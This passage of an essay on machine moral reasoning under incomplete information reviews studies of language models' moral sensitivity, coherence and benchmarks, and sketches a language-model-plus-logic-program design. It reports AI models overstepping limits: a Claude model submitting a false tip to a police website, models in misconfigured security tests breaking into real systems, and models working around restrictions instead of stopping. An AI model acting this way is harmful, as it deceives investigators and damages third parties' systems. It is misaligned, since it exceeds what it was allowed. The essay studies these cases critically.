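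*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether a machine will pay to get information for somebody else, using a text game for two agents. Each agent can either answer its own question for a reward or pay to find out which option is unsafe for the other agent and post a warning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid 98.9% of the time when the price was 0.15, but only 4.4% of the time when it was 0.40. Not paying is reasonable at the top of this range, since above 0.30 the agents do better overall if neither pays.

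A second experiment separated the agent's own interest from the group's. Sol always paid when its share of the benefit was slightly larger than the cost, but never when its share was slightly smaller, although the group would have gained. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where doing so was against its own interest, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. Malenfant reports that their explanations sometimes mentioned protecting the other agent. Payoffs are explicit in the game but rarely in real work. Still, some models will stop asking questions if an engineer charges them for each one and gives the benefit to somebody else.

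### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the model indicated on a form that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police, who heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October.

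The model had no information about the murder, so the tip was false whether or not anybody would read it. The model couldn't be certain from the page alone whether the tip would reach anybody. The page showed a police website, a real case and a form for tips, which suggested that it might, but an exact copy built for testing would have looked the same. It is unclear from the published accounts of the task whether its instructions described the pages as live. The model also had no way to observe what happened to the tip afterwards.

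The model didn't need to be certain that the form worked to have a reason to stop. Suppose that pressing "submit" improves the example task by 1 point, and that sending a false tip to real investigators does 100 points of harm. The model should then stop if there is more than a 1% chance that the form works. It could also have filled in the form without sending it, or chosen a harmless task, since it was making up the tasks itself.

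Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Anthropic classes most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't obviously fit that description. As the Associated Press describes the task, nothing was blocking the model, and it failed to recognise that it should leave the task alone.

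According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks some of the failures during evaluations of its Claude models might not have happened if the tasks had specified the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. It adds that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers that detect problems.

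In other cases, Claude models had explicit but false information about their situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them online, and they broke into real systems. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Finding out whether a situation is real has no value for a model that would act the same way in either case, so its priorities must change before better information can make it safer.

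Anthropic gives Claude general guidance on this in a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version notes that Claude often can't verify what people tell it, gather more information or consult a colleague before acting, and that somebody may be trying to deceive it. Claude should therefore prefer to raise concerns, ask questions or decline to proceed rather than take drastic action on its own initiative. It should also be slow to conclude that a situation isn't real, and should consider what would be at stake if it were. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, before this version, so the false tip isn't a fair test of the guidance.

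### Is it safe to do nothing?

With the police form, inaction would have done almost no harm. Inaction was also safe when Nora's mother phoned, but only because saying nothing had a value of 0. Suppose Nora has collapsed, and the paramedics need to know which medicines she takes. Only her mother knows, and phoning her would reveal that Nora is ill. Phoning still scores 10 if Nora wouldn't mind and −50 if she would, for an average of −2. But saying nothing now scores −20, because the paramedics would have to guess, so the robot should phone.

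The robot could first ask Nora's doctor whether Nora would object. If the doctor knows, that plan has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, which is 6 more than phoning immediately. The robot should therefore ask first unless the delay would lower expected utility by more than 6, in which case it should phone immediately. A robot that always stays silent when in doubt would neither ask nor phone.

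Stopping can also be dangerous once a task is under way. If a robot carrying an injured climber stops halfway down a mountain, the climber is still in danger. Anthropic's constitution recommends raising concerns before a task begins, because leaving it half finished may do more harm than either completing it or never starting. It also treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, and a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive step.

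What counts as "doing nothing" can depend on a technical choice. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst plausible goal, they needed a baseline for comparing rewards. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is if the baseline is its starting position, and to carry on as it did in training if the baseline is its typical behaviour there. The training baseline worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were much like the training maps. In a very different setting, carrying on as usual could be more dangerous than staying put.

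A machine can often do something useful without acting fully. The robot could tell Nora's mother that Nora will call her tonight, which gives nothing away and keeps both options open. It could also wait if the missing information will arrive by itself, for instance because Nora is due home in ten minutes. If the robot can't reach anybody and any harm from acting would be permanent, declining may be best, provided somebody else can still help or little is lost.

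A robot can also ask too many questions. Nora may answer the first few of the day carefully and approve the next forty without reading them. Her approval then carries no information, and the value of asking falls from 8 to 0. The result would be worse than if the robot had never asked, because it would treat a careless "yes" as permission. When engineers estimate the downside of asking a question, they should therefore include its effect on the answers to later questions.

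The robot can ask Nora less often by asking her for a rule that covers future cases. If her mother is likely to phone to ask about 20 more test results, the rule could be worth up to 20 × 8 = 160, which would justify a long conversation about what Nora wants to keep private. But circumstances can change after Nora agrees to a rule. If a later test finds something serious, the robot should ask her again, even if the rule already covers test results.

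## Do language models handle unfamiliar moral situations better?

The waterworks program floods a tunnel full of gas because it has no predicate for gas. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, so it needs no fixed list of predicates. If an operator types that tunnel A contains gas and runs under a school, the model can connect this with explosions, children and evacuation without a written rule about any of them. It can take in a description of a virtual meeting or a letter from a clinic just as easily.

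In this example, though, the operator did the hardest part by mentioning the gas. If she had typed only that the town was about to flood and tunnel A was empty, the model might not have brought up gas, even though its training text almost certainly included the fact that tunnels can hold it. Training on text largely fixes a lack of concepts, but it doesn't ensure that the model will use a relevant concept when nothing in the description prompts it.

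The gap is also harder to find in a language model than in the logic program. An engineer can read the waterworks program and see that it has no term for gas, but she has to test a language model to find out what it will overlook.

### Finding what matters and naming what is missing

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that most moral tests supply much of what the model would otherwise have to work out. The people who write test cases leave out irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and often end with a choice between two options. In one published case, a company sends a reviewer a product that she finds poor and possibly harmful. The case asks whether she should criticise it publicly or stay silent to keep on good terms with the company, so the question already contains both of the main considerations.

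Kilov and colleagues use the term "moral sensitivity" for the ability to pick out what matters from unfiltered information. Their tests cover five abilities, the first of which is moral sensitivity itself:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- judging how important each feature is
- giving reasons why each feature matters
- combining the reasons into a conclusion
- naming further information that could affect the judgement

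In the first experiment, six language models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 published cases. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each ability. A statistical model turned these choices into scores, with the human answers fixed at 0. A score of 0.2 means a language model's answer would be chosen over the human one about 55% of the time.

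No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five abilities. Four models were slightly but significantly better at naming missing information. DeepSeek V3, the best of them, would win about 55% of comparisons with people.

For the second experiment, the researchers wanted cases that no model could have seen in training. According to the published version of *Discerning What Matters* (2026), they chose 30 stories from a pool of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded language. An expert in moral philosophy then picked the best 12. In one, a volunteer called Ethan visits a family that wants to adopt a cat. The story mentions that Ethan is bisexual, that it has rained and that a train is passing. Without using the word "neglect", it also mentions that the three children are thin, wear clothes with holes and try to hug him, and that his boss tells him to keep quiet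 about what he saw.

Professional philosophers also answered these cases, and 586 new assessors compared the answers. In the table, "same" means no significant difference from the public.

| Model | Finding what matters, published cases | Finding what matters, new cases | Naming missing information, published cases | Naming missing information, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | Same | 0.17 | Not better |
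| o1 | 0.24 | Same | Same | Not better |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 | 0.22 | Not better |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 | Same | Not better |
| Llama 3.3 | Same | Same | 0.20 | Not better |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Same | −0.21 | 0.16 | Better |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest fall. With a score of −0.35, it would win about 41% of comparisons with the human answers. It also did worse than people at judging the importance of features (−0.34), as did Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.17). No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Gemini was the only model that beat people at naming missing information, and Kilov and colleagues show the size of that advantage only in a graph.

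They conclude that ordinary tests may overestimate models by removing the task of working out which details matter. That is plausible, but several things changed between the experiments. The new cases contained irrelevant details and fewer loaded words, and the models couldn't have memorised them. The assessors also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. We can't tell how much each change contributed to the results.

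The human score is also higher than an average person's would be, because the researchers kept the best of several human answers to each case. For each model, they used the first answer.

The philosophers did no better than the public, which Kilov and colleagues take as a sign that the public reasoned about as well. Another explanation is that the assessors, who were themselves members of the public, couldn't recognise a better answer. On average, 73% of them agreed with the majority about which answer in a pair was better. If eight assessors guessed, an average of about 64% would still agree with the majority.

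The result on missing information is also limited because the researchers asked every model directly what other information might be relevant, which prompted the models to look for gaps. Nobody asked Claude Haiku 4.5 that question before it sent its false tip to the police. A model can list missing facts well when asked and still act without them when it isn't.

Finally, the six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Their scores say little about how current models would compare with people.

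### Newer models and added noise

Much of the same group tested newer models in July 2026 and reached a more optimistic conclusion. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) presents MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in four kinds of social setting. A morally sensitive model, they reason, should list the same relevant features of a case after irrelevant material is added. The method needs no human assessors because it compares each model only with itself.

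The researchers added three kinds of noise: a short story placed before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of the clean and noisy versions. Another program converted the features into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The researchers matched each feature in one answer to the most similar feature in the other, then averaged the similarity scores. Identical answers would score 1.

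The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. To see what a bad score looks like, the researchers also compared answers about unrelated cases, which scored 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below that level under several kinds of noise, so the method can detect at least large failures. Noise often changed how many features the eight models listed, but Kilov and colleagues think it mostly affected how finely the models divided the same content.

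The researchers present the 2025 result as evidence against their earlier finding, but the two may be compatible. For MORPH-1K, they rejected cases with too few morally loaded words and favoured the clearest examples of each moral concern. In the 2025 experiment, they used cases with such words removed. A model that relies on words like "betrayed" could do well on MORPH-1K and badly in the 2025 experiment.

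An average can also hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists five features for a clean case but drops one of them, such as a patient's refusal of treatment, when the case is noisy. If the other four match at 0.90 and the closest match for the dropped one is only 0.61, the average is 0.84, which is typical of the published scores.

A stable answer can also be wrong. When Ben is about to get the last vial of penicillin, a model could leave the woman in the next bed who needs it out of both the clean and the noisy answer and still get a perfect score. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, since a model could give the same generic answer to everything. Their comparison with unrelated cases would catch that model, because its answers to those cases would match too, but it wouldn't catch one that always misses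 the same kind of harm.

Adding noise also doesn't test how a model responds to missing facts. Suppose a case states that a nurse asked Ben about allergies and he has none. Adding a sentence about the weather shouldn't change the model's answer, but deleting the sentence about the nurse should, because the model then has a reason to ask about allergies. MORPH-1K includes only irrelevant additions, so a model that never noticed a deletion could still pass.

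*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), from which MORPH-1K takes its short stories, comes slightly closer to testing whether a model can name what a description leaves out. One of its datasets has 250 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge people's everyday conflicts, and one of the five possible verdicts is "more information required". But here too the researchers added irrelevant material instead of removing relevant facts. Kilov and colleagues' direct question from 2025 still seems to be the closest test.

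### Good answers and good reasons

A model may ask about Ben's allergies because a blank record could mean that nobody checked, or because questions about allergies usually follow the word "penicillin" in medical writing. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., 2026) separates these possibilities by distinguishing moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

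The two models are equally good for Ben, but the difference between them appears when the facts change. If the record states that a nurse has just checked his allergies, a competent model will stop asking about them, while the other may keep asking. Competence therefore matters most in unfamiliar situations, where a model's good answers to familiar cases don't reliably predict how it will do. Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests of competence. UAB, a co-author's university, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision that people shouldn't leave to a model without evidence of its competence.

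Existing tests rarely show whether language models handle unfamiliar moral situations better. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar find in *Beyond Verdicts* that these tests focus on whether models match human judgements. According to *Position* (2026), the same researchers found that even tests of a model's justifications don't check whether the reasoning supports the decision. Fluent language makes that support easy to assume. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare this assumption to seeing faces in clouds.

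Researchers can look for moral competence without agreeing on the right answers by checking whether a model's decisions are coherent. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models three simulated jobs. In the first, the model monitors a chemical plant with a growing leak and must either intervene or follow its instructions to wait for a legal review. In the second, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks how the company uses personal data, and the model can answer directly or send a link to the privacy policy.

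The researchers wrote each scenario in five different wordings with the same morally relevant facts, and at five levels of stakes. They ran each version 100 times and measured three things:

- whether the decisions stayed the same when only the wording changed
- whether they moved in a consistent direction, if at all, as the stakes rose
- whether the model chose predictably or split its choices almost evenly

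In further runs, they added information that resolved the conflict, to see whether the model then took the option that everybody involved preferred.

For eight of the nine models, changing the wording alone shifted decisions by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the measured action in almost every run with one wording and in almost none with another, a difference of 99 percentage points. The models were much better at shifting their decisions in a consistent direction as the stakes rose.

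GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus were tested in both this study and MORPH-1K. The features they listed as relevant stayed fairly stable in MORPH-1K, but in this study a change of wording shifted their decisions by up to 97, 86 and 55 points respectively. The cases and settings differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can list the same considerations each time and still make different decisions.

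The runs with added information are the most relevant to incomplete knowledge. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes still disclosed details from the internal documents after the legal team had reported errors in them and the customer had asked for the link. GPT-5.4 handled the added information perfectly in that scenario, although its choices were unstable without it. These runs show whether a model uses a decisive fact once it has one, but not whether it would have asked for that fact.

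Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models. That is a lot to conclude from three scenarios, especially as several models were almost perfectly coherent in the chemical spill scenario. But the results do give good reason not to trust a moral test that uses only one wording.

They also penalize a model whose choices split evenly, though an even split isn't always a fault. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney. Even when they could choose a coin flip instead, the models nearly always picked a patient, whereas people were more often undecided. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, though they still didn't match the human pattern.

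The two findings are compatible. A coin flip openly gives both patients an equal chance, whereas a model that names one patient today and the other tomorrow presents each answer as a judgement. However, Dickerson and colleagues' test concerns indecision about values, since each profile contains all the facts that the choice is supposed to depend on. A model that never flips a coin in this test might still ask for more information when a fact is missing, such as a blood test result.

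### Are moral dilemmas a good test?

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that researchers who score machines on dilemmas have misunderstood what dilemmas are for. Its main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The game collected nearly 40 million data points, and some of the researchers behind it later proposed using people's votes to automate such decisions.

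A benchmark scores performance on a dataset. This works for labelling photographs, because a picture of an apple has a correct label. LaCroix argues that moral dilemmas have no correct answers by design. Philosophers change one detail of a case at a time to see when people's intuitions change, then look for a principle that would explain the changes. They conclude that if someone has these intuitions, the principle explains them. Matching a survey of people's intuitions therefore shows only that a self-driving car agrees with the average participant.

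He worries that manufacturers could use such scores to sell cars as ethical. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) adds that buyers may prefer a car that always puts its passengers first.

Someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts might reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that surveys would then be the right tool, but he objects that researchers often present their results as measuring how ethical a machine is, when they have measured how acceptable people find its choices.

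This is a strong objection to scoring machines against a survey, but the claim that dilemmas never have right answers goes too far. The trolley cases would be little help in testing a principle if people had no confidence in any of their judgements about them. Small variations on a dilemma can also have obvious answers. The logic program that let five people die when it could have sent the trolley down an empty track was wrong on any plausible moral theory. The objection also doesn't apply to most of Libert and colleagues' measures, which use dilemmas but treat either choice as acceptable.

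Dilemmas also supply facts that a machine deciding under incomplete information would have to work out for itself, as one of LaCroix's examples illustrates. In 2018, a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. The car's software had apparently kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and it made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In a trolley-style test, the car would have been given the information about who was on the road and had only to choose whom to spare, so a perfect score would have been no evidence that it could recognise Herzberg as a person.

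LaCroix allows moral dilemmas as a proxy if they represent what the researchers want to measure and the researchers are clear about what they are measuring. Trolley cases fail the first condition for decisions made under incomplete information, because they state every relevant fact.

### Joining a language model to a logic program

Language models can process descriptions of new kinds of situations, but their decisions may depend on how the description is worded. Logic programs give the same verdict whenever they have the same facts, but they can only handle things they have predicates for. An engineer could try to combine these strengths by having a language model translate a description into facts and rules, and a logic program work out what follows from them.

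Suppose the waterworks operator reports a smell of gas in tunnel A. The language model might add these lines to the program:

```
gas(a).
connected(a, school).
gas_enters(B) :- flood(T), gas(T), connected(T, B).
```

According to the first two lines, tunnel A contains gas and is connected to the school. According to the third, flooding a tunnel pushes any gas in it into connected buildings. The logic program can now derive that flooding A sends gas into the school, so a principle against endangering people rules out flooding A. The engineer can also read and correct the new lines, which she can't do with a judgement inside the language model.

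The translation is the weak point. If ten facts matter and the model has an independent 95% chance of capturing each one, it captures all ten only about 60% of the time. Under the closed-world assumption, the result could be worse than an unaided language model's answer, because a program missing the fact about gas would return a proof that flooding the tunnel is safe.

The engineer could use the model's sensitivity to wording as a warning. She could have it translate several rewordings of the operator's report and compare the results. If one translation includes the gas and another doesn't, the system should ask a person before it opens the gate. This would catch facts that the model sometimes omits, but not those it always omits.

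Libert and colleagues mention a related design, from another of their 2026 papers, that judges a decision by whether its justification withstands criticism. A critic could expose a missing rule about gas, but only if it raised the possibility of gas.

The tests of Olson and colleagues' SocialBot suggest that the logical half of such a system can work. But neither those tests, MORPH-1K, nor Libert and colleagues' scenarios showed whether a language model can supply the right new predicate. If the operator smells nothing and types only that tunnel A is empty, the combined system will prevent the accident only if the language model introduces the possibility of gas unprompted.
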